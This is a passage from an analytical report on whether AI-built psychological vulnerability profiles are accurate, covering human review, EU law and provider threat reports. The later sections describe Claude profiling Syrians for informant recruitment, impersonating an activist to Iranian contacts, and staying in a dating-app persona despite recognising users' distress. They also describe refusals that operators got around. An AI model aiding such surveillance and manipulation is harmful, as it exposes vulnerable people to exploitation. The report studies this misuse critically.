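| The same, with a person able to correct it | 56% |

In the human-assisted group, people corrected the AI's research in 8% of cases and its text in 48%. Three quarters of the changes to the text were minor, such as replacing a word or two. Heiding and colleagues concluded that human help was already becoming redundant because it added little for the time it took. Researching and writing an email took about 34 minutes by hand and about 2 minutes 40 seconds with the AI and a human editor. The fully automated version took no human time and cost about four cents.

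With about 25 people in each group, a gap of two percentage points is less than one person. Human help could have improved or worsened the results by more than 20 points, and the experiment would probably have missed it. The result shows that fully automated phishing could work well in 2024, with models that are now old. It doesn't show that human reviewers are useless, especially since their job was to make the emails more convincing, and nobody measured whether they made the profiles more accurate.

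The clicks can't validate the profiles either. Everyone in the human-expert group received the same email, which the experts had written for students and researchers in general. It did exactly as well as emails based on individual research, so the research may have added nothing to what a sender would know about any student. Heiding and colleagues call the agent's output "vulnerability profiles", but the example they print covers a person's interests, work, publications and colleagues, with no psychological weakness that a click could have confirmed.

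Among participants who explained their reaction, about 40% in the two AI groups said that personalisation made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the human-expert group. But this greater trust didn't lead to more clicks.

Later work has measured people's impressions more often than their behaviour. In the survey by Francia and colleagues, adding accurate details about people's jobs made simulated emails only modestly more convincing, and some details backfired. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared real phishing emails with emails that language models had written from social media data, and asked people how suspicious each email looked. The researchers didn't send the emails to the people they described, for ethical reasons. Neither study compared profiles that a person had corrected with unchecked profiles, so the question that Heiding's experiment was too small to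 answer is still open.

### Automation bias

Reviewers are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. It can make even a competent reviewer's check of most flags no more useful than approving them unread.

*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of mammograms classified correctly from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

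Real diagnostic systems may be wrong less often than this simulated one, which would give doctors fewer wrong answers to follow. But a system that flags rare vulnerabilities can easily be wrong more often. In the example with a 2% base rate, 86% of the flags were wrong.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a smaller effect among medical experts who judged whether tumour cells made up more than a quarter of a tissue sample. In 560 assessments with AI support, they switched from their initial judgement to the AI's opposing one 67 times. These switches corrected 29 mistakes but replaced 38 right answers with wrong ones, so the AI's advice made the experts slightly less accurate. Time pressure didn't make harmful switches more common, but it seemed to make the errors larger.

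The study reports an automation bias rate of 7% (38 out of 560). This isn't comparable with the radiologists' results, because the 560 include all the cases where the AI was right and couldn't have misled anyone. The experts also made their own estimates before they saw the AI's, which may have protected them from the bias.

Researchers disagree about how common automation bias is. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Many of the nine paid online participants to do tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. The effect was much weaker or absent when experts did something close to their own work. This could reasonably explain part of the difference, but the radiologists were also doing their own kind of work. The *International AI Safety Report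 2026* (2026) concludes that the strength of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the outcome.

Automation bias seems to persist with language models. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which doctors who used a state-of-the-art model showed significant automation bias, even when the model was wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that showing the reasons for an AI's decision doesn't consistently reduce this bias and can increase trust in a wrong answer. It also reports that people defer more when an answer is hard to verify.

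Both findings are a problem for reviewers of psychological profiles. A claim such as "she craves approval" is very hard to verify, and an agent can present it alongside quotations from Marta's posts. A reviewer who sees the quotations first may never consider other explanations for what she wrote.

### The case for less review

A good system may do better without human reviewers if they approve its mistakes and overrule its correct answers. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed cases with either a language model or their usual resources. The model alone did better than the doctors who used it.

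For yes-or-no answers, a reviewer improves a system's accuracy only if more than half of their changes are corrections. Suppose a system gets 90 of 100 answers right and a reviewer changes 15 of them. If 4 of the changes fix an error and 11 create one, the final score is 83. As the system improves, fewer errors are left to fix, so a reviewer has to be more selective to avoid lowering accuracy.

The argument against rechecking everything has become stronger for facts. Paleka and colleagues found that agents could match professional investigators at a fraction of the cost, so having an investigator recheck everything an agent found may cost a lot and correct little. If a dossier contains 500 statements and about 3% are false, reading all of them to find 15 mistakes is a poor use of time. It would make more sense to check the few statements on which the decision depends. A bank considering Marta's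 loan should confirm her debt, but it can ignore what the agent wrote about her holidays.

The argument is much weaker for psychological inferences. The doctors' cases had known correct answers, and tests had shown that the model could find them. There is usually no such evidence for an agent that infers that Marta is lonely, and even the best correlations from social media posts leave most of the differences between people unexplained. Clinicians also disagree about text, which is a reason to get better evidence or make no claim about her state of mind, rather than to trust the agent instead.

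The effect of less review also depends on who uses the profiles. A charity that offers free counselling fails 32 vulnerable people if a reviewer rules them out by mistake, so it might do better to contact all 1,140 people flagged and let them decline. But an employer that turns away everyone the system flags needs review, because without it the employer would wrongly reject 980 people.

### What European law requires

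The law can require a human decision even where a machine would be more accurate. Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Automatically refusing an online credit application is a standard example. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, Marta could still give her side, contest the decision and demand that a person step in. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on health data, which would include an inference that she is depressed.

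A decision can still fall under Article 22 even if an employee has signed it off. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing an automated credit score counts as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. European data protection authorities say in their guidance that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

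These rules don't guarantee that anyone checks a profile. According to *AI Profiling Builds Scores From 150+ Data Points* (Chen, 2026), the Dutch data protection authority warned in October 2026 that debt collection agencies were using AI to rank people without human review, and that this could be discriminatory.

Article 14 of the AI Act also requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include selecting job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

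These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. But Article 5's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities has applied since 2 February 2025, and human review can't make a banned practice legal. If a lender uses an AI system to find people whose debts cloud their judgement and pushes them into ruinous loans, the practice is banned even if an employee approved each offer.

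The Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. In Britain, which is outside the EU, Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* finds that intelligence agencies are similarly exempt from many of the rules on AI. Fraudsters ignore the rules. The legal duty to review is therefore weakest for the users with the most reason to find and exploit vulnerabilities, and stronger for banks, employers and public services.

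### What makes a review meaningful

Neither Article 14 nor Article 22 specifies how many mistakes a reviewer must catch. An organisation can formally comply even if its reviewer changes almost nothing, so it needs a way to measure what the review achieves.

The approval rate is a quick way to spot reviewers who aren't checking flags carefully. In the example, the careful reviewer approves 226 of 1,140 flags, or 20%, while the one who leaves most of them unread approves 76%. If validation has shown that only 14% of flags are right, a reviewer who approves three quarters of them must be approving most of the wrong ones. But a low approval rate doesn't prove that a reviewer is good, since a reviewer could reject 80% of flags at random.

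A better test is to add profiles that the organisation already knows to be true or false, without telling the reviewer which ones they are. Out of 50 false profiles, the careful reviewer would reject about 45 and the hurried one about 14. The test also needs some true profiles, or a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

Time often limits how much people can check. Reviewing 1,140 flags takes 19 hours at one minute each, but 570 hours at half an hour each, which is closer to the time needed to open the sources and make a phone call. A manager who allows 19 hours has in effect decided that the reviewer will look for obvious mix-ups and accept the remaining flags.

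It may also help if the reviewer reads Marta's posts and writes down a judgement before seeing the agent's, then compares the two. The pathology experiment suggests that this limits automation bias but doesn't eliminate it, and nobody appears to have tested it on psychological profiles. When the decision is important, the reviewer should also hear from Marta, because her account is the evidence most likely to be missing from the agent's profile. The GDPR already gives her the right to provide it in many of these cases.

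Deciding what to do next takes more than a psychologist's judgment. A clinician may confirm that Marta is depressed, but whether a bank should call her, lower her credit limit or leave her alone depends on the bank's duties to her and on what she wants. The person who decides needs the power to say no and should be accountable for the result. Even when the profile is good, a sales manager with a monthly target is a poor choice for this role.

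Reviewers also need to find out later whether they were right. A bank can ask customers after a supportive call whether they needed it, and it can call a small random sample of the people the reviewer cleared. Without that sample, none of the 32 vulnerable people the reviewer dismissed would be recorded as mistakes.

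## Comparing demonstrations with documented use

The last claim in the chain is that a profile still gives an advantage outside the laboratory, with people who have not volunteered for a study. Governments and criminals already use language models to look for weaknesses in real people, and the companies that make the models have published accounts of some of these operations. The accounts are good evidence that the practice exists, but they contain very little evidence about whether the profiles are accurate or change anyone's behavior.

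### A ladder of evidence

It is easier to compare claims about these systems after sorting them by what somebody has actually shown:

1. Volunteers: the system works on people who agreed to take part in a study.
2. Blind test: it works on strangers who don't know what the researchers are testing, and the researchers score it against an independent measurement.
3. Real use: somebody has used it on real people for a real purpose.
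4. Changed outcome: the people targeted did something they would not have done if the operator had ignored the profile.

Operators can use a system without testing it first, so real use is not evidence that the system would pass a blind test.

The Social-HUMINT and mass profiling studies both used volunteers. The romance-baiting study came closer to a blind test because participants didn't know that one of their two chat partners was a machine, but they had signed up for a study and the agent started without a profile. No published study appears to have tested vulnerability profiles on unsuspecting strangers. An ethics committee would be unlikely to allow it, since strangers can't consent to having their weaknesses exploited, so evidence about them comes from operators who didn't ask for permission.

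### Recruiting informants in Syria

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the most detailed case in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. An operator in China used Claude to profile people in Syria and then tried to recruit some of them as informants. The operator wanted information about ethnic Uyghurs who had joined the new Syrian army, in units that the Chinese government regards as terrorist. Anthropic considers the operation aligned with the Chinese government and thinks, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for state security.

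People set the aim and used software unrelated to Claude to collect messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. They also made the approaches, including offers of payment for reports on the units. Claude turned the messages into structured records in Chinese and picked out people who might be vulnerable because of financial stress, separation from their families or disillusionment with their cause. It rated how approachable candidates were, drafted messages in Syrian Arabic, translated replies as they came in and advised the operator during conversations that lasted several days.

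Financial stress and family separation are life circumstances, and many people in a country emerging from a long war have experienced both. A profile that lists them may be correct about many Syrians without identifying who is unusually easy to influence. The operator also looked for people with relatives still in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where most Uyghurs live. Only someone who can work with the Chinese security services can use those relatives as leverage. Disillusionment is the only item on the list that requires an inference about a person's mind, and it is the hardest to verify from group chats, where people complain, joke and say what their friends expect.

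The operator knew no Arabic and could not judge the messages Claude wrote, so the operator had Claude play an Arabic-speaking expert and check them for dialect, military vocabulary and the psychology of the target. Claude may well have been good at checking the dialect, but it had no new evidence about the target's motives and could have repeated its own mistakes there. This check was not human validation, even though the operation's paperwork might make it look as if a specialist had approved the approach.

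Claude declined several requests, including requests to conduct covert interrogation and create fake personas at scale, but it evidently did not decline to profile people's vulnerabilities or draft the recruitment messages.

Anthropic calls this the most operationally mature of its surveillance cases and suspects that the results went to an intelligence officer who would have taken over the contacts. It doesn't report how many people the operator approached, whether any of them agreed to inform, or whether the people Claude called disillusioned really were. Even a successful recruitment wouldn't confirm the profile, since the person might have agreed for the payment alone. The published account clearly documents real use, but it doesn't show that the profiles were accurate or that they helped recruit anyone.

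### Dossiers on religious figures and Iranian contacts

Another group of accounts, which Anthropic also links to a Chinese government-aligned operation, used Claude to write dossiers on religious figures. The subjects ranged from Catholic cardinals and the leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan to private citizens. Each dossier followed a template covering the person's China-related activities, any scandals, and their *zhuāshǒu*, a term Chinese officials use for exploitable leverage.

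A scandal is leverage in itself, so these dossiers depend less on psychology than the Syrian profiles do. But if the template requires an entry under leverage, a model will probably find something to write there even about a person with nothing to hide. A system that finds leverage on everybody has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero. A supervisor who sees only the finished dossiers may be unable to tell a serious vulnerability from an entry Claude wrote because the template required one. Anthropic doesn't report that anyone has used the dossiers to put pressure on their subjects.

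An influence operation aimed at Iranians made more ambitious claims about people's minds. Anthropic links it to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an opposition group in exile. The operators had an AI agent based on Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, then imitate him in political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realise that an AI was involved. The operators then used 51,944 archived messages from the conversations to build "psychographic dossiers" on the attitudes and motives of dozens of people in Iran.

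This is more text than most researchers have had. If there were 50 dossiers, the archive would contain about 1,000 messages for each, though some must have been the agent's own. The study by Peters and Matz used 200 status updates per person. People also tend to write more openly to someone they know than to the public. But these people were answering an impostor who wanted to talk about politics, so their replies may reveal much about their opinions and little about their temperament. Anthropic gives no measure of the dossiers' accuracy.

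It does describe one message that the impostor accounts sent, a made-up breaking news headline that went to more than 30 contacts at once. Even with the dossiers, the operators still found it useful to send a message that wasn't tailored to individual recipients.

### Criminal cases

A year earlier, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) described a criminal who used Claude to profile victims from data that malware had stolen from their computers. Claude sorted the websites each victim had visited into categories, such as social media and games, and the criminal ranked the victim's interests by how often they visited each site.

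The resulting profile of habits could show that somebody opens a betting site every night, but not whether that person is losing money, follows the odds for fun or works for the betting company. If a family shares the computer, the profile merges several people into one. Anthropic says the method allowed more sophisticated targeting in later attacks, but it doesn't describe any such attack. Anthropic found the criminal showing off the system on a Russian-speaking hacking forum. The victims and their data were real, but it is unknown whether the profiles ever helped to defraud anyone.

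Labels such as "psychological" need checking against the details. In the same report, another criminal used Claude to steal data from organisations, potentially at least 17 in a month, and to write extortion demands. Anthropic calls the demands psychologically targeted, but the examples it reconstructed mention budgets, salaries, donor lists and fines from regulators, all of which are leverage over an organisation.

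OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), published in July, describes a network in Cambodia that ran investment, romance and gambling scams and also impersonated the police. The scammers used ChatGPT to create fake personas, translate conversations and forge documents. They put emotional pressure on people with romantic language, promises of guaranteed returns, requests for secrecy and bonuses that were about to expire. Like the generic messages that did well in experiments, these techniques can work on many kinds of people. The published account contains no psychological assessment of any individual. The network may have been in contact with hundreds of targets, and the scammers wrote of individual victims losing thousands of dollars, though OpenAI couldn't verify the losses.

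A different Cambodian network came closer to assessing individuals. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), it ran a fake dating agency for Indonesian men, and its daily reports assigned each victim a "kill" value, the amount the scammers hoped to get in a final payment. This is a prediction about one person's response, and it is unusually easy to test because investigators who seized the scammers' accounts could compare it with what the victim paid. OpenAI makes no such comparison and doesn't explain how the scammers arrived at the figures. They might have based them on what each man had already paid.

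Scammers can also find vulnerable people without profiling anyone. A third network in the same report posed as law firms that recover money for fraud victims. It placed advertisements, and anyone who answered had probably just been defrauded. The FBI warned that this scam exploited the emotional state of people who had already lost money, particularly elderly people.

The largest case of this kind that Anthropic reported involved more than 20 dating apps run by a studio in China. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas sent about 2.4 million messages to at least 25,000 people, an average of at most 94 messages each. The studio advertised the service as fully human and charged people to keep chatting. The personas followed a fixed sequence of conversational stages, and Anthropic doesn't describe any profiling of users' weaknesses. The system did track whether users had begun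 to suspect they were talking to a bot.

The table places the main cases on the ladder.

| Case | Rung | Accuracy of the profiles | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social-HUMINT | Volunteers | Participants checked facts and rated inferences | They ranked options, and nobody tried to exploit them |
| Mass profiling study | Volunteers | About 3% of statements false in 20 dossiers | No attempt at influence |
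| Romance-baiting study | Volunteers, partly blind | No profile at the start | 10 of 22 installed the agent's app |
| Recruitment in Syria | Real use | Unknown | Approaches made, result unknown |
| Dossiers on religious figures | Real use | Unknown | Unknown |
| Dossiers on Iranian contacts | Real use | Unknown | Conversations held, effect unknown |
| Profiles of malware victims | Real data, no known attack | Unknown | Unknown |
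| Cambodian scam network | Real use, but no individual profiles described | Not applicable | Losses claimed but not verified |
| Fake dating agency | Real use | Predicted payments not compared with actual ones | Losses claimed but not verified |

None of them meets the highest standard of evidence. Even with proof that a victim paid, investigators would still need to know how similar people responded when the operator didn't use a profile.

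### How to read a provider's threat report

Nearly everything known about these operations comes from the companies whose models the operators used. The companies can read the requests and replies, so they can reliably report what the operators asked for and what the models produced. They are less certain who the operators were, and they usually know least about what happened to the targets.

Companies also have an interest in how their threat reports read, because the reports present their models as powerful and their staff as vigilant. Outsiders can't inspect the conversations to check these accounts. Press coverage adds little independent support, since articles that repeat a company's account all rely on the same source. For example, AsiaOne's *How Anthropic says Claude was used for weapons, spying and cyber operations* (2026) presents the cases "as alleged by Anthropic".

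Some parts of the reports have outside support. Anthropic found a company building a commercial system to profile social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf, and the system closely matched a brochure that the journalism network Forbidden Stories had described in 2023. OpenAI banned a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had written about a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and its investigators then found the campaign's hashtag on public websites. Brochures and public posts can't confirm a private judgement that a man in Syria has lost faith in his cause.

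The cases are also a selective sample. Anthropic states that they "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found, so nobody can use them to estimate how common vulnerability profiling is. Failed attempts may be missing, since an operator who got useless profiles and soon gave up would be unlikely to appear in the report. Operations that never used Claude or ChatGPT are absent.

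Even for the selected cases, each company sees only part of the operation. In Syria, the operator collected the messages with other software, and in the dating apps, other companies' models suggested replies and produced images. Anthropic writes that it can't observe an influence operation after it goes live and has to rely on public sources. It found that most of the content from such operations drew little or no authentic engagement. It rates the operations on a six-point scale by how far their content spreads, so even a high score wouldn't show that anyone had changed their mind.

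The reports' information about results often comes from the operators. OpenAI warns that its main evidence about the fake dating agency's impact is what the scammers themselves typed. Their messages suggest an income of thousands of dollars a day, but scammers may exaggerate when reporting to a boss. The claim that an Iranian organisation profiled 6,388 people in a single year also comes from the organisation itself.

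These limits are a reason to read the reports narrowly, but not to ignore them. *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem*, from the market research firm Forrester, argues that security teams who dismiss such reports as hype create blind spots, because only the model providers can see this activity. That is a fair reason to accept that the activity exists, but it doesn't show that the operators' profiles are accurate.

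Documented use shows that operators found the output worth having, but their reasons may have had little to do with accuracy. A contractor may get paid for each dossier, and an office that has to file a report every day may use the output just to meet that requirement.

Some operators may also never discover their mistakes. In one of Anthropic's cases, a Chinese police academy student got Claude to produce guidance naming ten private citizens for what the security services call "control", which includes coercive questioning, close monitoring and stopping people from filing petitions. If the police stop a woman who never intended to file a petition, the prediction that she would file one appears correct because none arrives, and the police have little reason to believe her if she says it was wrong.

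### Whether use has overtaken the research

On one reading of these cases, operators are now well ahead of researchers. They have used vulnerability profiles on people who never consented, while published research has studied almost only volunteers. The review of 74 studies of AI in open-source intelligence found that even human oversight of such systems had hardly been tested. Operators can also use material that no ethics committee would approve, such as stolen browsing histories and private conversations with an impostor. The weak correlations from public Facebook posts may therefore underestimate what an operator could infer. Some operators may also have tested their profiles and kept the results secret.

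The other reading is that AI mostly speeds up ordinary intelligence work and fraud. Long before computers existed, recruiters of informants looked for people who were in debt, separated from their families or disillusioned. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) that AI makes state surveillance cheaper and more efficient but doesn't fundamentally change whom governments target. The operators in Anthropic's surveillance cases mostly pursued the same dissidents and diaspora communities as before. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) similarly sums up the findings on hacking as cheaper attacks rather than new ones.

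The published details favour this second reading. Claude's work in Syria was mostly translating, sorting, drafting and formatting, which an Arabic-speaking analyst could have done more slowly. None of the surveillance cases involved Anthropic's most powerful models, possibly because the work didn't require them or because the models' safeguards deterred the operators. In either case, these operations are not evidence that AI has a new ability to identify psychological vulnerabilities.

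The first reading is right only that people are already acting on profiles that nobody is known to have validated. The operators are more willing than others to use the systems, but no published evidence shows that they know more about whether the systems work.

Speed alone can still do a lot of harm. Anthropic reports that a Chinese religious-affairs intelligence unit, apparently the one behind the dossiers on religious figures, once had many teams of analysts and now consists of a single office that produces thousands of investigations a month. Suppose such an office used the hypothetical system, with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, to screen 3,000 people a month. If 2% of them were vulnerable, the system would correctly flag 48 people and wrongly flag 294 each month. When each investigation took an analyst a week, an office had to choose its subjects carefully, and a private citizen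 was rarely worth the time. Even if Klein is right that governments target the same communities, they can now investigate many more of the people in them.

### What provider safeguards stopped and missed

Providers can intervene mainly by having the model refuse a request or by banning the account. Anthropic and OpenAI report that they banned the accounts they connected to these operations, and both shared information with other companies and the authorities. OpenAI's investigation of the Cambodian network described in its July report began with a lead from WhatsApp, which could see part of the operation that OpenAI couldn't.

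A ban is most useful before an operation reaches anyone. Anthropic caught the commercial system for profiling people in Iran and the Persian Gulf while it was still a pilot, and found no evidence that its makers had used the later stages of their surveillance process against real targets. In the dating app case, tens of thousands of people had already talked to the personas before the ban.

Claude's refusals were inconsistent. In a case involving two Iranian surveillance units, it refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda but agreed to many requests to build surveillance software. In the case of the ten Chinese citizens, it first refused to produce the report but later did. Another Chinese security office received daily intelligence briefings over many sessions without intervention, and some of these briefings profiled specific activists. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards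 performed inconsistently and says it is using these cases to improve them.

Claude failed differently on the dating apps, where it stayed in character in practically all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. No one had asked it to find vulnerable people, but in a few of these exchanges users disclosed a serious illness or acute distress. Claude's reasoning identified the harm, yet it continued as the persona instead of refusing.

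Even after a firm refusal, an operator may just turn to another model. ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign against Takaichi, but about two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI concludes that the operation went ahead without its model, though the posts it could find attracted hardly any attention. Klein told Axios that some operators have moved to open-source models after Anthropic's safeguards or bans became too much trouble.

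A provider cannot control a finished system that runs on someone else's model. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service that covers about 25 million SIM cards and can write a dossier on the user of any phone number. Anthropic banned the consultant, which ended the use of Claude in the design work. The ban did not affect the platform, which runs on local models inside the country.
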